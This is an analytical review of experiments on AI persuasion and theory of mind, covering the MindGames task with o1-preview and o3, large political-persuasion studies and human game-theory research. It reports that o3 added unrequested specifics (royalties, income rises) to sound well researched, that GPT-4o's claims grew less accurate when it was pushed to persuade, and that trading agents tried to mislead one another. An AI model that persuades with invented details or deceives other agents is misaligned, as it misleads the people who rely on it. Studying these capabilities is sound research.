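A persuader may tailor an argument to the listener or use one that works on most people. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviews more than ten features that could make a language model persuasive. Theory of mind is only one of them, alongside broad factual knowledge and the persuasive writing in training data. Experiments with OpenAI's o3 suggest that a model can persuade some listeners without theory of mind. When o3 had no information about the people it was talking to, it persuaded them about as often as human persuaders did, although it rarely asked what they knew or wanted. It almost always failed with a program that only the right facts could persuade.

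### The MindGames persuasion task

Moore and colleagues use the MindGames persuasion task to test planning theory of mind through conversation. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, each of which may raise, lower or not affect each of three attributes. In a scenario about AI policy, the attributes are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. A proposal's value to the target rises by a point for each change the target likes and falls by a point for each change the target dislikes. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals, while the target is missing four.

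In the paper's example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. The target likes safety, speed and trust, but doesn't know that A raises speed, that C lowers safety, or that B raises both speed and trust. The scores below are invented to fit this example.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the facts it starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
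| Also that A raises speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B raises speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins the game by making two disclosures but loses by disclosing everything. Praising A isn't enough to win, because it only produces a tie, and the target, a bot, settles ties in favor of the proposal it initially preferred.

Of the nine facts, two help the persuader, two hurt and five make no difference. A persuader who names n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

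(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance, given that, of having named both helpful ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, at six facts. A persuader could still beat this figure with a simple rule that involves no theory of mind.

In the revealed condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and values, and can win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask about these. The target is a bot that answers questions truthfully but never volunteers information, and rhetoric has no effect on it.

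### The first study

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 124 people and five language models. People won 29% of games in the hidden condition and 22% in the revealed condition. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, won 78% in the revealed condition. In the hidden condition, its win rate was 11 percentage points lower than people's and not significantly better than chance.

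Models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o, won at most 20% of games even in the revealed condition. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped o1-preview work out which facts to disclose, but not to find out about the target bot. On average, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5. In about 40% of games, people asked about everything the bot knew and valued, but no model did so in more than 23%.

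The researchers then tested several versions of the hidden condition, with 20 games each. A hint that the persuader might ask about the target's preferences did not improve o1-preview's success rate. Showing the model one successful game raised the rate from about 20% to 60%. Requiring it to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing at each turn raised the rate to 80% (95% interval roughly 58% to 92%), about as high as in the revealed condition.

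Moore and colleagues argue that knowing to ask is part of theory of mind, because it shows that the persuader has a working model of the target. This is a fair point about o1-preview's default behavior, but a single example probably didn't teach the model how beliefs and desires cause choices. More likely, it could already use information about the target but didn't usually collect it. The finding may not generalize, because DeepSeek-R1 improved only when it had to choose between asking and disclosing, and models without reasoning training asked more questions without winning more.

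### Three experiments with o3

In 2026, Moore and colleagues ran the bot experiment with o3 and compared its results with the human results from 2025. They then replaced the bot with people. In the second experiment, the targets played a role with assigned values and received a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, the targets judged the proposals by their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

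| Target | Condition | Human persuaders | o3 | Games (human, o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% | 202, 200 |
| Bot | Revealed | 22% | 65% | 199, 200 |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 34% | 51% | 44, 43 |
| People playing a role | Revealed | 35% | 66% | 62, 35 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% | 57, 23 |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% | 48, 18 |

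With human targets, o3's lead is statistically significant in the revealed condition (p = 0.005 and 0.013) but not in the hidden condition (p = 0.10 and 0.58).

People did better than o3 at persuading the bot when its knowledge and values were hidden, but o3 did better when they were revealed, so the results point to more than one ability. This is probably because people were better at finding out what the bot knew and valued, while o3 was better at calculating which facts would change the bot's choice. People did no better when the bot's knowledge and values were revealed, which suggests that calculation limited them.

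The next table shows the average number of questions and disclosures per game in the hidden condition. The questions counted are those about what the target knew or valued.

| Target | Human questions | Human disclosures | o3 questions | o3 disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People playing a role | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People with their own values | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

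With the bot, o3 asked questions, but it also disclosed more than twice as much as people did, in a game where disclosing one fact too many can lose. In one published conversation, o3 began by praising its proposal for raising development speed and public trust, both of which the bot disliked. It didn't ask about the bot's preferences until its fourth message. It then claimed that the proposal affected safety far more than anything else, although o3's instructions gave no effect sizes and the bot ignores effect sizes anyway.

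With people playing a role, o3 asked less than one question every two games, yet it won about half of them.

### Would the same messages have persuaded the bot?

Moore and colleagues also worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation with a human target. In the hidden condition of the role-playing experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of people, but its messages would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games. The figures for human persuaders were 34% and 2%. When people judged by their own values, o3 persuaded them in 66% of games across both conditions, and its messages would have persuaded the bot in 12%. For human persuaders, the figures were 45% and 4%.

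Because o3 was good at persuasion but showed no sign of planning theory of mind, the researchers conclude that the two are separable. Cicero was roughly the opposite, since it modeled other players in detail but persuaded people less often than humans did.

The experiments support part of this conclusion. They show that a persuader can win people over without planning which facts to disclose, but they don't show that o3 had no model of its listeners. Human persuaders had shown they could plan disclosures for the bot, yet they did as badly as o3 on this check in the hidden condition. A persuader who understands people well may fail the check because they realize that a friendly listener will agree without carefully chosen facts. In the published conversations, o3 also answered objections as they came up. When one target worried about protein in a plan for school lunches, o3 replied that dietitians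 had designed the meals to provide enough.

The gap between 51% and 2% also makes the listeners' choices look less sensible than they were. In the role-playing experiment, people made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games. In 20%, they made a different choice that was equally good on the information they had been given, and in 19% they made one that was better for them given all the facts. They almost never made a worse one. In the worked example, A is better for the target than C given all the facts, so a target who simply trusts the persuader ends up better off, though she still misses B, which is best for her. Targets earned a $1 bonus whenever they chose their best proposal, and the average bonus was $0.09.

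Some of the gap may also come from measurement error. The bot relies on GPT-4o to detect disclosures, and in a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater thought contained one. Missed disclosures would make the bot look harder to persuade. But even doubled, its success rates would be far below those for people.

### Other explanations for the results

The bot may have been an unfair test for a language model. It answers only the question asked, gives scripted replies and doesn't switch when two proposals tie. Models learn from conversations in which people volunteer what they want, and the human targets also volunteered this. But people won 29% of games against the same bot, so its rigidity can't fully explain o3's 6% win rate.

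Poor memory or weak planning might also produce a low score in the hidden condition. Moore and colleagues noted in 2025 that a persuader must track up to 17 pieces of information. But o1-preview still won 80% of games in the version where it chose between asking and disclosing, which also required it to remember the bot's answers. At least for that model, the main problem seems to have been deciding to ask.

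The results with human targets are less secure because the researchers discarded many games, keeping only those in which the target's first choice matched the assigned or estimated values. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games in the role-playing experiment and 224 of 370 in the experiment with people's own values. The most striking figure, o3's 94%, is based on 17 successes in the 18 games left after the researchers excluded 78% of the games in that condition. Its 95% interval runs from about 74% to 99%.

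Including the discarded games changes some results. With people's own values, o3's lead over human persuaders in the hidden condition becomes significant, but its improvement from the hidden to the revealed condition is no longer significant. So there is little reliable evidence that o3 gained from knowing what its human listeners thought. These games are also an imperfect test, because some targets may have favored the persuader's proposal from the start.

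Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have succeeded by flooding people with information, but their statistics offer little support for this. Once they accounted for who the persuader was, persuasion was not clearly more successful in games with more disclosures, and in the role-playing experiment longer messages were associated with less success. However, o3's messages were more than twice as long as people's, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from other differences between o3 and people.

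The count of disclosures also leaves out details that o3 added. The task specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower each attribute, but when o3 discussed ocean energy with people who were using their own values, it described slow turbines that would shelter fish, a 2% royalty for local towns and a 12% rise in coastal incomes. Such details can make a proposal sound well researched to almost any listener.

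The o3 model dates from April 2025, so newer models may do better in the hidden condition. GPT-5 did better than people when Slater and colleagues asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects. But the model controls what every character sees in those tasks, so they are more like the revealed condition and don't test whether GPT-5 would ask a listener what she wants without being told to.

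### Personal information in larger studies

Another way to test whether persuaders need a model of the listener is to give an AI system information about the listener and see whether it becomes more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

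When GPT-4 had personal information about participants, its odds of moving them toward its side were 81% higher than those of human opponents without that information (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did not benefit from the information.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal information isolates the effect of personalization. The original article reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds with personal information, with an interval from −3% to +128% (p = 0.07). The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal information outperformed human debaters, but not that the information was the reason.

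Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about political issues and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and her reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
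- They trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions, reasons, demographics and politics.
- They used the same kinds of information to train a second model, which picked the most promising of several possible replies.

Overall, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points, so the effect of personalization was roughly equal to the increase associated with one or two extra claims.

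Claims could persuade without being tailored to the listener, and many were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o focused on facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped, since telling another model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

Two of the strategies that depend most on the listener, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing involves drawing out the listener's experiences and views. Both also did worse than the instruction to focus on facts, perhaps partly because they produced fewer factual claims.

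The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. The 81% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with people, and the 0.43-point figure comes from comparing language models with and without personal information. Salvi and colleagues' corrected interval for the second comparison is wide enough to include a very small benefit. With their sample, an increase in the odds of less than about 53% would not have been statistically significant.

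If the benefit really was larger in the debates, message length may explain why. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each of three stages, so its choice of arguments mattered. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o could make more than 25 factual claims in a conversation, and some of them would probably appeal to a given listener even if the model had no information about her.

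Neither study compared a persuader that models its listener with one that does not. Models without personal information could still respond to what people said. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Adapting to the listener may have contributed to this, but a conversation can also include more facts.

In some political conversations, the listener reveals very little. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 19,145 people. The median participant wrote 68 words, while the chatbot wrote more than 600. Even so, in the first of the two experiments, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Focusing on facts did not reliably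 increase persuasion. It made GPT models less persuasive, with GPT-4.1's average effect across two issues falling from 17 points to 13.

Personal information can also mislead a persuader. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports that GPT-4's messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to readers' personal attributes. The paper suggests that GPT-4 may misjudge what people in narrow demographic groups believe, or that the best arguments for a policy may have little to do with who is listening. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, caution that stronger models or other methods might do better.

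One experiment found a large effect from personalization. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three stocks that were about equally good investments, discuss them with an AI system and then rank them again. The system argued for a ranking chosen in advance. For half the participants, it framed its arguments around their demographics and values, using the same evidence in the same order as for the other half. This raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move toward the system's ranking. Matching the style of the messages to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

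Personalization may have worked here because of the type of decision. The right choice between a risky stock and a steady one depends on what the investor wants, so her values are directly relevant. A voter's age or education is much less useful for predicting which argument about the minimum wage will persuade her.

### When a model of the listener is needed

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) bases its tests on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender controls what information a receiver gets, and the receiver then chooses the action that seems best to her. The sender's best policy depends on what the receiver already believes and what she stands to gain. A persuader therefore needs some idea of the audience, but not necessarily of the individual.

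Suppose 30% of a seller's products are good. An easygoing buyer will buy a product if it has at least a 50% chance of being good, and a cautious buyer requires at least 75%. The seller commits to a public test that passes every good product, and chooses how many bad ones it also passes.

| Share of bad products that pass | Chance that a passing product is good | Sales to easygoing buyers | Sales to cautious buyers |
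|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 7 | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| 1 in 7 | 75% | 40% | 40% |

If every buyer is easygoing, the seller can use the first test without learning anything about individuals. If the two types are equally common and the seller can't tell them apart, the second test is better because it leads to a sale 40% of the time, compared with an average of 30% for the first. A seller who recognizes each buyer's type can use the right test for each and sell 50% of the time, which is 10 percentage points more than with the second test alone. Recognizing individuals increases sales here only because the best test depends on the buyer's type.

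The same reasoning fits the experiments. The MindGames bot's values and knowledge change from game to game, and a fact that persuades it in one game can make the persuader lose another, so the persuader has to learn what this particular bot values and knows. In political persuasion, the aim is usually to move average opinion, many listeners respond to the same facts, and an irrelevant fact rarely does much harm, so a general idea of the audience is nearly as useful as a model of each listener. Choosing investments falls in between, because several answers are defensible but people want different things from their investments.

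To talk someone out of a particular belief, a persuader also needs to know what that person thinks. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which tailored conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. According to Jones and Bergen, the study's researchers attributed the reduction partly to the model's familiarity with obscure versions of these theories. A rebuttal of the standard version may not address the reason a particular believer finds convincing.

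Adding a listener model to a persuader may make it more persuasive. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained a small language model to consider possible objections and gave it a separate module that predicts how much the listener agrees with each one. It persuaded better than GPT-4o, with a relative gain of 39.4%. But its listeners were other language models. The small model had also been trained specifically to persuade, so the comparison doesn't show how much the listener model contributed.

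A persuader also needs to put less effort into modeling a listener who is open. A cooperative listener volunteers her wants and objections, so the persuader only has to respond. The persuader has to question a reticent listener, and o1-preview and o3 failed at this.

Persuading a suspicious listener would be harder still. The MindGames bot treats every disclosure as true and infers nothing from what the persuader leaves out. An opponent in poker or Diplomacy has good reason to question omissions, so a persuader in those games also has to consider what the listener will infer from silence.

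## What studies of human players show about separate abilities

Studies of human players suggest that understanding others and general reasoning are partly separate abilities, but tests of either explain only a little of how well a person plays. Psychologists designed the Sally-Anne test and its successors for people, and the expectation that high scorers will handle other people well also comes from research on people. Since these theory-of-mind tests predict play only weakly even among humans, a weak link between scores and play among language models is not surprising.

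### Children in two games

In *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes*, Fe, Gill and Prowse (2020) tested 730 children aged 5 to 12 at five Spanish schools. They measured theory of mind with short stories and questions about what the characters believed or wanted, including what one character thought about another's beliefs. They measured reasoning with Raven's matrices, in which a child picks the missing piece of a visual pattern. Age-adjusted scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.28.

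The researchers take this as evidence that the tests measure different skills, and they cite an analysis of 77 earlier results that found a similar correlation of 0.24 between theory of mind and intelligence. But on their theory-of-mind test, children under nine answered only four relevant questions, each with two possible answers, and older children answered six. Scores on such a short test are noisy, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.28.

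The children then played a game in which each of two players asks for 1 to 6 tokens and receives that many. A player who asks for exactly one fewer than the other gets 10 extra. A child who doesn't think about her partner will probably ask for 6. If she expects her partner to do that, she will ask for 5, and if she expects 5, she will ask for 4. Given what the children chose, asking for 5 earned the most, an average of 6.8 tokens compared with 6.0 for asking for 6.

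Children asked for 5 about 19% of the time. An increase of one standard deviation in theory of mind raised this by 1.7 percentage points, and the same increase in reasoning ability raised it by 1.9. The theory of mind effect fell just short of the usual 5% significance level. But when the researchers split the children at the median theory of mind score for their age, those above it asked for 5 about 5 percentage points more often, a clearly significant difference. Both abilities seem to help a little, and about equally.

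In a second game, one child divided ten tokens with another, who could then give one back. In one version, the first child could split the tokens evenly or keep eight, and in the other, she could split them evenly or keep only two. An even split is generous in the first version and selfish in the second, although the receiver gets five tokens either way. Children with better theory of mind were more likely to consider this difference when deciding whether to give a token back, while reasoning ability had no influence.

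This result shows a dissociation in only one direction. Fe and colleagues expected it because the game is so simple that reasoning ability should matter little. The gift game also doesn't measure success, since giving a token back always leaves the receiver worse off.

### Whether depth of reasoning carries over between games

Economists use levels to describe how players choose in games like the token game. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and so on. If strategic skill is one general ability, a person's level should be similar in different games. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* with 116 students at Ohio State University, who played ten games of two kinds without learning the results.

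In the four undercutting games, a player usually wins by choosing exactly one less than the opponent, much as in the token game. In the six guessing games, each player tries to match a multiple of the other's guess. In one, the player may guess from 100 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times the opponent's guess, while the opponent may guess from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times the player's. A level 1 player assumes that the opponent will guess 600, the middle of the opponent's range, and answers 0.7 × 600 = 420. A level 2 player expects the opponent to reason the same way from 300, the middle of the player's range, and guess 1.3 × 300 = 390, so she answers 0.7 × 390 = 273.

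The table shows how often a player's estimated level was the same in both games, or kinds of game, that the researchers compared.

| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A student's level in one kind of game did not predict her level in the other. Rankings weren't consistent either, since 25.0% of pairs of students switched order between the two kinds of game, 22.7% kept the same order, and the rest tied in at least one.

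These results are weaker evidence against a single ability than they first seem. Students' levels hardly agreed even between one guessing game and another, and a measure that unstable is unlikely to correlate with anything. The students also may not have been reasoning in levels in these games. Only 14% of their guesses exactly matched the prediction for any level, compared with 49% in an earlier experiment that gave people longer instructions and checked that they could work out a best response. Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have many rules of thumb for games, and that the way a game is presented affects which one they use.

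A higher level doesn't always mean better play. Level-2 students had the highest expected earnings because most of their opponents were at level 1.

The students also took five short tests. Only the Cognitive Reflection Test, which asks three questions whose obvious answer is often wrong, predicted expected earnings. It predicted levels only in the guessing games (p = 0.010), while a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, often used as a measure of theory of mind, predicted levels only in the undercutting games (p = 0.015). Neither result in this apparent double dissociation would survive a correction for the ten comparisons made.

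Some students adapted to their opponents by reasoning more deeply against those who had scored well on the tests. None of the five tests predicted which students would do this.

### Reading a market with insiders

Insiders are traders with private information about what an asset is worth, and other people can sometimes infer that information by watching them trade. Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010), in *Exploring the Nature of "Trader Intuition"*, examined whether theory of mind helps people do this. They showed 43 people recordings of experimental markets, pausing every five seconds to ask whether the price would be higher, lower or unchanged five seconds later.

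Bossaerts, Suzuki and O'Doherty (2018), in *Perception of intentionality in investor attitudes towards financial risks*, report that accuracy correlated at 0.30 with the eye test and at 0.35 with an animation test, but did not correlate with a test of mathematics and logic. In the animation test, people watch two triangles and a circle move in what most viewers see as a scene of bullying, and predict how the triangles will move.

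With 43 people, though, even an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.30, so the study can't establish that mathematics matters less than theory of mind. The triangle test also resembles the market task, because the market appeared on screen as circles that moved, grew and shrank. Someone good at predicting moving shapes might do well at both, and the researchers said the display might have contributed to people's success.

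In a larger study, *Forecasting Skills in Experimental Markets*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2021) had 125 people each watch 60 recorded markets and estimate the asset's true value. Scores on the triangle test and on a test of reasoning were unrelated (correlation −0.04). When prices were close to the true value, better reasoning improved the estimates, and so did better theory of mind if the display was detailed enough. When prices were far from the true value, reasoning made no difference, and better theory of mind may have made estimates worse for people with the most detailed display (p = 0.064), perhaps because they saw intentions in meaningless price movements.

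The researchers also measured manipulativeness, with questionnaire items such as whether a person would pretend to like someone to get favors. This is the closest measure of persuasion in these studies, but it captures willingness to manipulate, not skill at it. Manipulativeness was at most weakly related to the other two scores, and people who scored higher on it made better estimates when prices were misleading. This was the only one of the four main effects that remained significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple tests. People who manipulate others may be quicker to suspect that traders are doing the same.

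Abilities can be separate and still depend on each other. Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter (2018), in *What Makes a Good Trader?*, found that theory of mind helps traders judge the quality of market signals, but only traders who can also process the signals benefit from this. Similarly, some language models have an accurate belief about an opponent but can't work out the best response.

### Theory-of-mind tests and rock-paper-scissors

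Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, tested the link between theory of mind and play in 433 people. Each person completed questionnaires and tests that gave seven scores, and played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a predictable program, a partly random program or another person.

People who were better at following nested beliefs (what A thinks that B believes) did somewhat better against the predictable program (coefficient 0.26, interval 0.02 to 0.49). The researchers estimated 42 such effects, and this is the only one they report with an interval that excludes zero. Even if none of the scores predicted anything, about two of the 42 intervals would exclude zero by chance.

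The study is also weak evidence that theory of mind doesn't matter, because luck has a large effect on a 20-round game. For a player who chooses at random, the standard deviation of the final score is about 9 percentage points, while the average scores against the three kinds of opponent all fell between 50% and 65%. The study also couldn't separate reading an opponent from acting on that reading, because it inferred each prediction from the player's own move. Anyone who chose rock counted as having predicted scissors, so "prediction accuracy" was just the share of rounds won.

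Nguyen and colleagues then reduced the seven scores to two factors, which did predict results against the partly random program and against people. But they derived the factors separately for each kind of opponent. The second factor mainly reflected empathy in one case and a preference for analytical thinking in another, so it is hard to know what it measures.

Skill at following nested beliefs correlated at 0.55 with the eye test, but also at 0.44 with a cube-folding puzzle that involves no reasoning about minds. This suggests more overlap between social and non-social reasoning than Fe and colleagues found in children. Some of the overlap may reflect effort, since the participants worked online and a careless person will do badly on every test. The researchers excluded only people who failed both attention checks.

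None of these studies measured how well people persuade others. Fe and colleagues cite an experiment in which training improved adolescents' negotiating skills. The training taught them to understand other people's perspectives, but it had other parts too, so the improvement can't be credited to perspective-taking alone.

### What brain activity adds

If calculation and opponent modeling are separate in people, they might depend on different parts of the brain. Bruguier and colleagues scanned 18 people while they watched the recorded markets. The paracingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that is often active when people think about others' thoughts, responded more strongly to price movements when insiders were present. Regions involved in arithmetic and logic showed no such difference. The comparison would not reveal calculation that both kinds of market required, so people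 may still have been calculating.

Giorgio Coricelli and Rosemarie Nagel reported a similar pattern in 2009 for a guessing game in which players aim for a fraction of the average number. Players who reasoned at higher levels had more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. According to Bossaerts and colleagues, success in this game correlated with theory-of-mind skills but not with mathematical skills. *How social cognition can inform social decision making* reports that part of this area is more active when people play rock-paper-scissors against a human than against a computer.

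The location of brain activity is weak evidence by itself. Bossaerts and colleagues warn against "reverse inference", the assumption that an active region must have the same function as in an earlier experiment. The same prefrontal region is active when people track a hidden physical cause behind random events. Researchers have not found a clear boundary in the brain between inferring what someone thinks and inferring any other hidden state, so opponent modeling may be ordinary inference applied to people.

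Researchers can learn more about what a brain region does by disrupting it than by observing it. Bossaerts and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment with the employee-and-employer inspection game, in which people normally consider how their own choices will change what the other player expects. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the temporo-parietal junction, a region toward the back of the brain, players stopped trying to influence their opponent's beliefs. This is good evidence that such attempts depend on the region, but showing that calculation is separate would also require a disruption that impairs calculation and leaves these attempts intact.

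### Whether tests made for people work on language models

Even a test that predicted human play well might not work for language models. Riemer and colleagues point out that people usually act on their predictions. Similarly, a person who passes a theory-of-mind test usually has other abilities that the test doesn't measure, such as remembering the rules of a game, but a language model may have learned to answer the questions without them. In SimpleToM, for example, models often recognized that a character was unaware of something but predicted her behavior as if she knew, which would be odd in an adult.

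Adults have broadly similar brains and upbringings, whereas models can differ greatly in size, training and whether they reason before answering. If every adult has enough of some ability, that ability can't explain why some adults play better than others, even if nobody could play without it. Weak correlations among people therefore don't show that theory of mind is unimportant, and a model that lacked it could do far worse than the human results would suggest. We also can't use the correlation of 0.28 among Spanish children to estimate how closely theory of mind and reasoning are related in models, because better training may improve both.

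An experiment with AI agents resembles the market studies. Blockworks' *Our paracingulate advantage*, a newsletter article from 2026, reports that agents with private information kept it to themselves and tried to mislead one another. But they had difficulty reasoning about what the others knew, even with only three traders. The article concludes that language models apparently have no theory of mind. This conclusion goes too far, because an agent might also fail by miscalculating, and human traders need both abilities as well.

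Instead of using tests, researchers could have people and models play the same game. *Assessing Actual Strategic Behavior to Construct a Measure of Strategic Ability* proposes measuring people's strategic ability from their behavior in strategic interactions, and researchers could apply the same idea to models. The argument for using a shared game is that everyone faces the same rules and payoffs, and a win counts the same however the player achieved it.

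This is a fair way to find out whether people or models play a particular game better, as long as both have the same information about earlier rounds. But a score alone doesn't show which ability produced it, and good play in one game may not carry over to another.
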